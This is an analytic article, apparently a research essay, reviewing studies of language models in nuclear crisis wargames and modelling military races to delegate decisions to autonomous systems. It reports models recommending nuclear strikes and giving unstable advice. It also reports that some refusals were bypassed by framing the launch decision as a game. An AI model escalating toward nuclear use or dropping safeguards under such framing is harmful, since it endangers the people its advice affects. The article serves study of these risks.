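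Nuclear threats seldom made the other side back down. Axios reports that opponents de-escalated 25 percent of the time when an enemy used nuclear weapons, and Payne's post gives the same figure for tactical weapons. In his paper, however, the 25 percent covers all 268 nuclear-level moves with a visible response, including mere announcements. For moves at the tactical level or above, the main text gives 18 percent, and a count in an appendix gives 4 out of 28, or 14 percent. The paper doesn't explain why these two figures differ.

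Payne told Axios that the models are "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold". The King's College statement makes a partial exception for GPT-5.2, which limited its strikes to military targets and described them as controlled. All three models did treat strategic nuclear war as a separate line, but they drew it far above the first use of any nuclear weapon, where human leaders have kept theirs since 1945.

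### Asking the question 380,000 times

In the summer of 2026, Jensen and colleagues asked models single questions, repeating each one many times, instead of having them play a game. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios in which the model recommends what a state should do. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis. The others deal with arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and whether a state should build its own nuclear weapons.

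The researchers put different real countries into the same scenario and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, such as a warning that the state's survival was at risk. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, for a total of 380,560 answers. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and four Chinese models: DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.

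Each escalation question offers five answers: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The models chose a nuclear answer in 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM) of cases, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 percent of its answers. It also recommended no escalation most often, in 58 percent, so an average would not show how widely its answers vary.

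The models hardly ever declined to answer. Even GLM, which had the most trouble, refused only five times and failed to give a valid answer about 200 times, out of more than 47,000 attempts. A staff officer who asks one of these models whether to threaten a nuclear strike can expect a recommendation.

That recommendation may change if the officer asks again. When the models were asked each escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the prompts. Even a model that gives its most common answer 85 percent of the time would give it all five times on only about 44 percent of prompts. But such a model would give the same answer at least four times on about 84 percent of prompts, and the models tested did so on only 67 percent, so they were seriously divided on a good share of the questions. Some of the disagreement may come from a tendency to pick whichever option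 is listed first, because the researchers shuffled the order of the answers each time.

Seven of the eight models also chose nuclear answers most often when the state they were advising was North Korea. Jensen and colleagues point out that this may be strategically appropriate, since countries differ, but that their method can't establish whether it is. It could also reflect a stereotype the models learned from what people write about North Korea. This affects any wargame in which a model plays the adversary, because the country's name may partly determine the outcome before play begins. The added sentences about survival and nuclear options raised the rate of nuclear answers for three models.

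Four of the seven researchers work for Scale AI, and the other three for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Scale AI sells to the military, including through its Thunderforge contract, so it has an interest in how safe such models appear. But the results aren't very favorable to the models, and the team has published its scenarios, prompts and answers, so outsiders can check the work.

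### Why 95 percent and 23 percent don't conflict

Payne's figure is a share of games and the benchmark's is a share of answers, so comparing them can't show that the models' play became calmer between February and August, or that Payne's game exaggerated the danger.

An average game in Payne's tournament lasted nearly 16 turns, and both players made a decision each turn, so a game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision independently carried the 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use that Gemini showed in the benchmark, at least one side would use a nuclear weapon in about 45 percent of games. The lowest rate of nuclear threat or use in the benchmark was 8 percent, and at that rate 92 percent of games would include a nuclear threat or use.

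Payne's appendix counts 28 moves at the tactical level or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both players also made such a move on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of about 650 choices, or 11 percent. The tournament looks much less extreme when measured by share of choices, although even one nuclear strike would be a disaster in reality.

In a game, however, each decision affects later ones. A threat on turn 6 changes what the opponent does on turn 7, and a model that is losing on turn 14 is in a situation its own moves helped create. The benchmark's scenarios never develop, so a model's earlier choices can't limit its later ones. Payne's models played leaders trying to win, while the benchmark's played advisers choosing from five options. The benchmark's main figure also combines nuclear threats with nuclear use, while Payne reports them separately.

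Repeated questions can show whether a model's answer is stable and what changes it, but only a game can show an escalation spiral. Researchers could combine the two methods by taking a position from one of Payne's games, such as turn 19 of Regime Survival, and asking the same model for its next move a few hundred times. If it chose nuclear strikes nearly every time, the situation would explain the result. If it did so one time in ten, the game Payne recorded would have been an unlikely outcome.

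Companies have since released stronger models than those tested in either study. Payne's tournament used a version of Claude from May 2025, which was nine months old when he published, and the benchmark used newer versions of Claude and Gemini than his. Live Science reported that work on how this behaviour changes between generations was under way, but there seems to be no published repeat of the tournament with the newest models. It's hard to guess what one would find. A more capable model might escalate less because it is better at seeing where a spiral leads, or more because it is better at noticing that the rules give territory to whichever side escalates further.

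## Do the models cause the escalation, or do the games?

The models and the games probably both contribute. A model that holds back in one game may launch a nuclear strike in another where it is instructed to win, but under identical rules some models launch nearly every time and others never do. Researchers have attributed the escalation to the models' training texts, the game's goals and available moves, the wording and language of the prompt, and the fictional setting. Most of their experiments had no human players, so it is unclear how much of this behaviour is specific to machines.

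### What the models have read

Panda and Reddie suggest that models escalate because writing on nuclear strategy covers threats much more than de-escalation. Its founding authors, such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, were mostly concerned with showing resolve, and few people have written about how to live with defeat. Government statements add to the imbalance because deterrence works only if the enemy believes the threat. Officials therefore sound readier to use nuclear weapons in public than they may be in private, and models learn from what they say in public. Rivera and colleagues, whose models led eight invented nations, had already suggested in 2024 that a research field focused on how states escalate might have biased the models, as Discover Magazine's *AI Wargames More Likely to End in Nuclear Attack* reported.

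Panda and Reddie call this explanation plausible but admit that any account of how models weigh such material is very uncertain. Some indirect evidence supports it. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports that France invaded Russia in 1812 in every AI-played Napoleonic game, whatever the state of the game. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that GPT-4-Base escalated most in the study by Rivera and colleagues. It was the only model in that study that had not been trained further on human ratings, so its behaviour came most directly from the texts it was trained on.

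But the texts can't be the whole cause. AI companies keep their training data secret, but they all draw heavily on public writing, and their models still behave very differently from one another. The eight models that Jensen and colleagues questioned also advised states against building nuclear weapons in at least 99 percent of answers, although scholars have written at length about why states want them. If models simply reproduced the literature, they would probably have recommended building them more often.

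### Telling one side to win

League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that the games cause the escalation. They gave AI players a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, and let each side set its own aims and describe its moves in its own words. The crisis ended without war, though with some nuclear demonstrations. They then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the crisis again ended without war, this time with no demonstrations. Finally, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons went off.

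They ran each version only a few times, so the peaceful runs don't show that those versions were safe. If "a few" means three, a version that led to nuclear use in 60 percent of games would still have a 6 percent chance of producing three peaceful ones. But the peaceful runs are hard to reconcile with the 95 percent rate of tactical nuclear use in the tournament that Payne (2026) described in *AI Arms and Influence*. At that rate, three peaceful games in a row would happen about once in 8,000 tries.

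The runs can't show why the results differ. Payne's models pursued goals set by the game and picked from a fixed menu of actions. League and Dawson used neither feature in their first two versions, and they say they don't know which change mattered. Their third version suggests that the models didn't need a menu to choose nuclear strikes, because its players apparently still wrote their own moves. A menu that lists nuclear strikes may still make them more likely.

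A US-China game from 2024 provides better-controlled evidence that goals matter. Lamparth and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 advise an American president whose carrier group faced a crowd of Chinese militia boats. They ran 80 simulated games for each version of the briefing, with and without the president's priorities. The priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis. Adding them made GPT-3.5 recommend firing at Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often. GPT-4 became 24 points less likely to choose each of two rules for holding fire. So instructions that included avoiding escalation made both models less restrained, presumably because protecting the crews came first. The menu of options was the same in both versions, so it can't explain the change. Both models are now old, however.

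### A defenceless opponent in four languages

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models under identical rules. Two invented nations, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource called oranium, and the model advises Alpha, the only one with nuclear weapons. The first nine rounds follow a fixed script that ends with Alpha arming its weapons. In the tenth and final round, the model picks a level of pressure from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). A launch wins the game by destroying Beta, which can't retaliate. In the prompt, Alpha's leadership expects to win, and there is no mention of civilians or ethics. Launching is therefore always the best move under the rules, and the experiment measures how often models decline to launch.

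Alpha was either losing (10 percent of the oranium to Beta's 55), level (30 each) or winning (55 to 10). Touchent ran every combination 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each of five models launched, first for the English runs and then for the Japanese.

| Model | Alpha losing | Level | Alpha winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 / 43 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
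| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 / 90 | 93 / 17 | 40 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 / 0 | 33 / 0 | 7 / 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 53 / 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 97 |

The rules alone don't determine the outcome, since when the score was level, Claude Opus never launched in English and GPT-5.2 always did. But GPT-5.2 was also the most restrained model in Payne's games without a deadline, so neither "aggressive" nor "peaceful" describes it. Its behaviour depended on the game, most likely on the final round and the certainty that nobody could strike back.

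Switching from English to Japanese made a large difference to the Claude models and Gemini Pro. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in more than 80 percent of runs under every condition. Changing the language can apparently have a large effect on models that launch less readily, but it doesn't always. Gemini Flash 3, for example, launched in 79 percent of English runs and 85 percent of Japanese runs when Alpha was winning.

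Touchent used the game that Alpha was already winning to separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the reasoning's language, telling Claude Sonnet to reason only in English or only in Japanese. Given an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs when it had to reason in English and 37 percent when it had to reason in Japanese. Given a Japanese prompt and told to reason in English, it launched in 80 percent of runs, which is not reliably different from 93 percent. Most of the effect therefore came from the language of the reasoning.

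A more troubling finding in the same data is that an instruction with no strategic content more than doubled Sonnet's rate of nuclear strikes. With no instruction about how to reason, Sonnet launched in 40 percent of English runs. Telling it to think in English, which it was presumably doing anyway, raised that to 93 percent, while telling it to think in Japanese left the rate almost unchanged. Touchent suggests that the demand for deliberate analysis in English pushed the model towards pure calculation.

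Touchent links the effect of Japanese to a vocabulary shaped by the atomic bombings, including a prefix that marks a piano or a streetcar as irradiated. This would be a version of the training-text explanation, in which a model learns different habits from each language's texts. The evidence is thin. The Japanese name for Hiroshima appears only once in 8,646 pieces of reasoning, and French also cut Sonnet's launches to zero when Alpha was winning. Claude Opus translated the prompts, so quirks of its Japanese may account for some of the difference.

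Wording also changes a model's advice in crises where nobody mentions nuclear weapons. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava and colleagues asked five models for free-text advice on a Taiwan Strait crisis and scored how far pairs of answers differed in meaning. Identical texts score 0, swapping in synonyms gives about 0.08, and changing the meaning gives about 0.37. Answers to the same prompt differed far more than synonyms could explain. In one pair from GPT-4, which scored 0.73, one answer advised withdrawing a struggling destroyer and sending no more troops, while the other advised spending $200 million on automated defences and letting sailors use flares and sound cannons.

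The researchers then turned off the randomness in the models' choice of words and rephrased the prompt in 20 ways that kept its meaning. The answers still varied about as much as answers to a single prompt with a little randomness left in. So an officer can't get stable advice just by turning off the randomness, because the next officer will phrase the question differently. But unstable advice isn't necessarily aggressive. Both of GPT-4's answers included talks at the United Nations.

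### Calling it a game

Touchent used a board game partly because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike. All nine complied when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Safeguards that fail under this framing won't do much for a headquarters that uses models for wargaming.

When a model refuses to answer outside a game, there is no launch rate to compare with the one in the game, so the refusal doesn't show that a fictional setting makes models more willing to strike. Jensen and colleagues asked models for direct advice to real countries, got almost no refusals, and found that nuclear strikes made up less than 2 percent of answers. But their questions offered milder options and no guaranteed victory, so the low rate may have nothing to do with the absence of a game. Lamparth and colleagues stressed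 to the models that the players were only role-playing as military decision-makers, and the results didn't change, though both versions were openly simulations. A cleaner test would present one crisis twice, once as a game and once as a real request for advice, and count refusals separately from decisions not to strike.

### Would people do better?

Lamparth and colleagues also ran their game with 107 people from the military, intelligence, government and universities, divided into 21 teams. Each team acted as the US National Security Council in a crisis set in 2026. In the first of two moves, the team recommended rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-enabled weapon against the militia boats. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team planned a response. The models got the same briefing and simulated a whole team's discussion.

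The two moves offered 21 actions. GPT-3.5 matched the experts' frequency on 13 of them and GPT-4 on 8. This may overstate the agreement, because a statistical test with only 21 human teams could easily miss a real difference. In the first move, the models chose "Hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did, but they also gave the AI weapon a bigger role. GPT-3.5 tended to let it fire by itself, and GPT-4 tended to let it choose targets while a human fired. After the misfire, the models chose to increase defence production and offer economic incentives more often than the experts did.

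Payne cites this study as finding that models were significantly more aggressive than people. The study's own conclusion is more cautious. It found that the models were more prone to escalate in the first move but showed no clear pattern in the second. The models' overall aggression score rose closer to the human level when they simulated a discussion instead of stating their actions directly. But the score is a poor guide to danger because it counts gathering intelligence and launching an invasion as one aggressive action each.

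A group of experts may be no more peaceful than a model, but its members can object. The human teams had real arguments, while the simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to. Describing all the simulated players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did.

Restraint can also invite an attack. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) describes a game in which a human team playing China faced two American councils, one run by people and the other by AI. The AI council signalled that it wanted to minimise confrontation, and the China team attacked the Taiwanese-held islands of Kinmen and Matsu. The China team backed down against the human council, which had seemed readier to fight. The institute thinks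 the different signals influenced the decision to attack. It also warns that Americans were playing China, and a single comparison proves little. Still, counting only each council's own aggressive moves would make the AI council look like the safer player.

Nobody can yet say whether people would use nuclear weapons less often in these games than the models do. Lamparth and colleagues' game had no nuclear options, and Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues didn't test people. No leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but players in a game know that nobody will die. Panda and Reddie note that, anecdotally, wargames overstate people's willingness to use nuclear weapons.

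### Turning the escalation down

Elbaum and Panter tried to make a model escalate less without retraining it. They rebuilt part of Rivera and colleagues' game and used Mistral-7B, a small model whose makers had done little to make it safe. They changed either the prompt or the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely word. They ran each version ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
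|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask for private thoughts on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask for private thoughts on how to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The last request added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. It cut violent escalation by more than 80 percent and nuclear actions to zero. But the original version had only about six nuclear actions in all ten games, possibly all from just one or two games. The crisis still got worse over the course of the game with every change tested, only more slowly.

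Lowering the temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable moves more often, cut the escalation score by almost half. The score should have risen if the most probable moves had been the violent ones, so much of the escalation in this game came from improbable moves picked by chance. Chance may also explain many of DeepSeek's nuclear answers in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, since 78 percent of them came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers. It doesn't explain Gemini's, because Gemini recommended nuclear use most often but was also the most consistent of the eight models on escalation.

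Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that escalation isn't a fixed property of a model and that a user without technical training can reduce it. But if 50 words can halve escalation, other words can raise it, as Touchent's order to think in English did by accident. An officer under pressure is more likely to type "we must not lose the strait" than to ask for thoughts on de-escalation. Elbaum and Panter also didn't measure whether the nations that escalated less achieved their goals, so some of the improvement may be the kind of restraint that made GPT-5.2 lose its open-ended games against other models.

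A simple instruction is therefore reassuring only if it still works under pressure. Researchers could test this by adding the de-escalation request to one of Payne's games at the point where GPT-5.2 is losing and has one turn left. If the model still holds back, armed forces would have a safeguard that is easy to add, provided they keep the wording the same and test it again after every update to the model. If it launches anyway, the instruction works only in milder crises, where it is least needed.

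### An experiment to separate the explanations

League and Dawson propose holding the model version and scenario fixed while varying whether the game sets the goals and whether players choose from a menu. They think a few hundred games would be enough. Adding language, a second model and human players would test most of the other explanations too.

The researchers could start with their border crisis, with Red under orders to resolve the dispute on its terms, a menu of moves, and an English prompt. This version should lead to nuclear use in roughly half of games, because if every game went nuclear, no change could raise the rate and small reductions would be hard to see. The researchers would then change one feature at a time.

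| Change | Result that would implicate this feature |
|---|---|
| Let Red choose its own goal | Nuclear use falls sharply |
| Let players write their own moves | Nuclear use falls although Red keeps its goal |
| Make the model reason in Japanese | Nuclear use changes although the rules don't |
| Use another company's model | Nuclear use differs under the same rules and prompt |
| Let people play | People use nuclear weapons much less often than the model |

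With 100 games for each version, the researchers would detect a fall in nuclear use from 50 percent to 30 percent about four times in five. Testing the starting version and the four machine changes would take 500 games. Changing one feature at a time would miss some combined effects, such as a language that affects only hesitant models, so the researchers should repeat the language test on each model. To test the training-text explanation directly, they could retrain an openly available model on histories of crises that ended in compromise and compare it with a copy retrained on the same amount of unrelated text.

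The human games would cost the most. With one expert on each side, 20 games with the goal and 20 without it would take 80 people, fewer than Lamparth and colleagues recruited. Forty games would probably be enough to detect a fall in nuclear use from 80 percent to 35, but not from 80 to 60. If experts with orders to win used nuclear weapons about as often as the models did, the game would be the main cause of the escalation. If the experts kept finding compromises in positions where the models launched, armed forces would have a strong reason not to let a model's advice decide what they do in a crisis.

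## Why would rivals delegate decisions that neither wants to delegate?

Each rival may delegate because it expects the other to. American planners made a version of this argument in the targeting manual that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. They wrote that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried.

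The sentence comes from a new chapter on the future of targeting, so it is a prediction, not an order. The planners also cautioned that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas", that automation doesn't replace human thinking, and that commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war. They called for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but didn't write any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies do "not autonomously select or strike targets". This describes present practice, so it doesn't rule out what the planners predicted.

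The planners expect AI to improve targeting data, but they argue for complete autonomy because of speed and competition from rivals. Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, made the same case more bluntly in 2016 when he asked how the United States would respond if its competitors built "Terminators" that made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, calls this a classic security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure and lead them to do the same.

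### Several pressures at once

Competition puts several pressures on armies to adopt autonomy, though officials often speak of it as a single force. An army could relieve some of these pressures without letting a machine choose a target.

Speed matters most in defence. Dan Driscoll, then US Army secretary, said in September 2025 that a drone swarm is "a nearly impossible idea for even human beings" to handle, according to Fox News' *Army pushes battlefield AI as counter-drone fight takes center stage*. A gun turret has seconds to fire at an attacking drone. People have longer to decide on most targets on a strike list. A bridge, for example, will still be there in eight minutes, so an army that automates the decision to hit it saves time it may not need.

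Jamming drove Russia and Ukraine towards terminal guidance, and it would continue even if both armies promised to keep people in charge of attacks. A fibre-optic cable avoids jamming without delegating any decisions, but only as far as the cable reaches.

An army needs autonomy to use hundreds of thousands of drones only if it wants to launch many of them together. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in October that the Pentagon would be handling "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year", and millions later, according to Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). The Army alone plans to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. If a pilot can fly ten a day, a thousand pilots would use up all 340,000 in 34 days. Without autonomy, though, launching 1,000 together would take 1,000 pilots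 at once.

A rival's secret progress is harder to deal with, because nobody can count software the way they count ships. In the First World War, fear of French work on poison gas encouraged Germany to develop its own. Scharre recounts that this led to more suffering on both sides and no significant military advantage for either. CEPA, a think tank that studies European security, points out that there are so many statistics on who leads in AI, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that a selective writer can tell any story. An official who believes his country is behind can therefore find statistics that support his belief.

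Money and careers would encourage adoption even if every rival stopped. In its 2027 budget request, the Pentagon asked to raise funding for its autonomous warfare group from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Vincent reports that the leaders of Project Agincourt planned to direct the services on new career fields in robotics. The Army is also creating autonomous units in branches from aviation to engineering, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. An officer who has spent ten years in such a unit will have a personal reason to oppose cutting it. Project Agincourt's promise to drop systems that do badly in tests and combat would counter this pressure, if its leaders keep it.

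### A game for two armies

Suppose two rivals, North and South, must each decide whether to keep people in charge of attacks or delegate control to machines. Each scores 3 if both keep human control. If only one delegates, it gains a military advantage and scores 4, while the other scores 0. If both delegate, neither has an advantage, and each scores 2 because it has less control over its wars.

Machines also cause accidents, so whoever delegates loses a further c points on average, where c is the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage. For example, if there is a one in ten chance of losing 5 points, c is 0.5.

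| | South keeps human control | South delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **North keeps human control** | North 3, South 3 | North 0, South 4 − c |
| **North delegates** | North 4 − c, South 0 | North 2 − c, South 2 − c |

If South keeps control, North gets 3 by also keeping control and 4 − c by delegating, so it delegates when c is below 1. If South delegates, North gets 0 by keeping control and 2 − c by delegating, so it delegates when c is below 2. South's choice works the same way.

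When c is 0.5, North and South each do better by delegating, whatever the other does. Both therefore delegate and end up with 1.5, although each would have had 3 if neither had delegated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither side is aggressive or foolish.

When c is 1.5, each side does best by copying the other. If South keeps control, North gets 3 by doing the same and 2.5 by delegating. If South delegates, North gets 0.5 by delegating and 0 by keeping control. It is therefore stable for both to keep control, and also for both to delegate. North does better on average by delegating if it thinks the chance that South will delegate is above c − 1, which is 50 percent when c is 1.5 but only 20 percent when c is 1.2. So in this range, fear of a rival's secret progress can be enough to decide the outcome, even if the rival has made none.

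When c is 2.5, North keeps human control even if South delegates. Delegating would give North a payoff of −0.5 instead of 0, because its own machines would harm it more than falling behind would.

Nobody has measured these values. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which uses a similar table to describe the race to build human-level AI, warns against relying much on anything except the order of the payoffs. The cut-offs of 1 and 2 here depend on the numbers chosen. Other numbers would still produce three ranges as long as catching up with a rival is worth more than getting ahead of one, which seems right for most armies.

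A stronger objection in the same paper is that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the game, North and South choose once and simultaneously, so neither can provoke the other, but real armies watch each other for years. With c at 0.5, North gains half a point a year while it delegates alone and loses one and a half points a year once South copies it. Delegating first therefore benefits North only if its lead lasts more than three times as long as the period that follows. That makes it a bad choice if both sides can buy the same chips. But a government that expects its rival to delegate anyway won't accept this argument, and much of the disagreement about racing is over whether the rival's choice is still open.

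### When somebody else pays for the accident

States that underestimate c will delegate too soon. If c is 2.5 but both sides believe it is 0.5, both delegate and each gets −0.5 instead of the 3 they would have gotten with accurate estimates.

There are good reasons to expect such mistakes. Because of schedule pressure, testers of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem caused a crash in 2000 that killed 19 people. The program manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests. Scharre uses this case to show that armed forces can take large risks without knowing how large they are. They also tolerate accidents better than most organisations do. Accidents caused nearly a third of deaths among US service members between 2006 and 2020. In 2019, RAND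 researchers found the Pentagon's testing of AI "nowhere close" to ensuring that the AI was safe, so the department could hardly have known c at that time.

Hegseth has nevertheless asserted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," according to Lawfare, a national security law site. Alignment means how closely an AI system does what people intend. In the game's terms, he is claiming that c is small compared with the harm from falling behind. He may be right about much of the Pentagon's software, but c needs to be estimated separately for a weapon that selects its own targets.

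A state's beliefs about its rival can also lead it to delegate. The US National Security Commission on AI predicted in 2021 that Russia and China would probably field systems with less testing than American ones. If North believes South underrates c, it will expect South to delegate. In the middle range, North will then delegate too, even though its own estimate of c is correct.

States may know how much damage delegation will do and still ignore the part that falls on others. Suppose each side's machines cause 2.4 points of expected damage, but three-quarters of it falls on the opponent, perhaps because the machines strike across the border by mistake. North counts only the 0.6 it suffers from its own weapons, so it delegates, and so does South. Each then suffers 0.6 from its own machines and 1.8 from its rival's, leaving it with a payoff of −0.4. If each had to bear all the damage its own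 weapons did, neither would delegate. When the victims are civilians in a third country, the table leaves out their deaths, so both armies may score well.

In the worst case, one side's machines are enough to cause an accident that would ruin both sides. Once South has delegated, North already faces the whole danger and adds nothing to it by delegating too, so both sides delegating is stable however terrible the accident would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for the race to human-level AI, in which competitors keep racing however large the catastrophe would be. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes instead that only the competitor who skips safety runs the risk.

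Military accidents include both kinds. A drone that turns on its own troops harms the army that launched it, while one that starts a war harms everyone. But the argument for ignoring a shared catastrophe weakens if each side's machines add to the danger. If North's machines would add as much risk as South's already have, the cut-off is 2 again, and a large enough c again stops both sides from delegating.

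### What inspectors could change

Verification would let each side reliably check whether the other has delegated. In the middle range, this alone could prevent delegation. An army that can see its rival's officers still approving each attack has no reason to delegate, because it prefers a payoff of 3 to one of 4 − c.

Below 1, a state that sees its rival hold back learns only that delegating would work, so verification has to come with a believable threat to respond. If inspectors would discover the change within a month and South would copy it the month after, North can expect a very short lead followed by years at the lower score. Verification and the threat together turn a prisoner's dilemma into a choice in which patient states can do better by holding back.

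Human control is hard to verify because it leaves few physical traces. A drone with an approval step can look exactly like one without it, and a software update can remove the step overnight. Inspectors could ask for records of who approved each strike and when, but few armies would show an enemy those records because they would also reveal how the army fights.

Scharre makes the more modest proposal that states could voluntarily explain how they test military AI, and could fund safety research and test facilities as a signal too expensive to fake casually. This might help by correcting a rival's estimate of c, though it wouldn't prove that anyone keeps people in charge. Armies normally hide their failures, but an army that wants its rival to hold back benefits if the rival knows how often such weapons hit the wrong target.

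### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known mathematical model of how competition erodes safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability equal to its own s and otherwise causes a disaster.

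A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If another team wins safely, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each of the n teams then has a 1 in n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety level, s, by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, which measures how much skill counts. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than losing, where e measures its hatred of its rivals. But the cut also makes disaster slightly more likely in the 1 in n cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s equals μ/(en), and if that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety, s = 1. Teams are therefore more careful when skill counts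 for more, and less careful when there are more rivals or more hatred.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader cuts safety just far enough that the second-place team gives up trying to overtake it. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between the teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster.

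The table applies the model's formulas to full enmity and a μ of 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In the model, more competitors usually make the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, so can information about who is ahead. A team that knows it is barely ahead has a strong reason to cut corners on safety, while a team that doesn't know where it stands chooses a level of safety that suits its average prospects.

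Both results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can make the race slightly safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others. With e at 0.5 and μ at 4, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five. When enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

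The harmful information in this model is about how good each team is, so the result doesn't imply that inspections are dangerous. Inspectors in the delegation game would check what each side has chosen to do. An agreement that confirmed human approval of attacks, without revealing how well either side's drones perform, would provide the useful information without the harmful kind.

The model fits a military rivalry only loosely. It has one finishing line and one winner, whereas Russia and Ukraine have repeatedly copied and overtaken each other. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster affects every competitor equally. The model's conclusion that ignorance is beneficial applies least well to military rivals. Teams in the model that know nothing assume their rivals are average, but a defence ministry that can't see what its enemy is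 building will often assume the worst.

### Is it an arms race?

Scharre, of the think tank CNAS, accepts much of this reasoning but rejects the term "arms race". He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which two or more comparable rivals raise military spending abnormally fast in response to each other rather than to domestic pressures. Military budgets normally grow by 4 or 5 percent a year after inflation, compared with more than 10 percent, and sometimes 20 or 25, in an arms race.

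Military AI was nowhere near this when Scharre wrote. One estimate put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre adds that AI is a general technology like electricity rather than a weapon, citing the political scientist Michael Horowitz for the comparison. In a later interview summarised by Rodriguez, he put AI's share of the budget at roughly 1 percent and called the rivalry an "adoption competition" that the organisation best able to use the technology will win.

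If the delegation game is in its middle range, a minister who announces an arms race makes each side more certain that the other will delegate. Scharre wants governments to avoid the phrase "arms race" for that reason. But the game can arise without large budgets. Two armies could spend only 1 percent of their money on AI and still remove the human approval step from weapons they already own, so low spending doesn't show that delegation is far off.

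### Slow buyers and cautious commanders

Armed forces are often bad at adopting the technology they have chosen. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It seems to have fielded only hundreds by the deadline, according to a Washington Times review cited by DroneXL (2026), though the exact number is secret. Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that some of the drones were unfinished or only concepts when the Pentagon selected them. In exercises, the software often failed to identify targets or coordinate groups of vehicles.

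In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee was still complaining, in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, that new technology was being bought too slowly and that lessons from recent wars hadn't reached training. So a government may decide to delegate decisions to machines and find years later that it can't.

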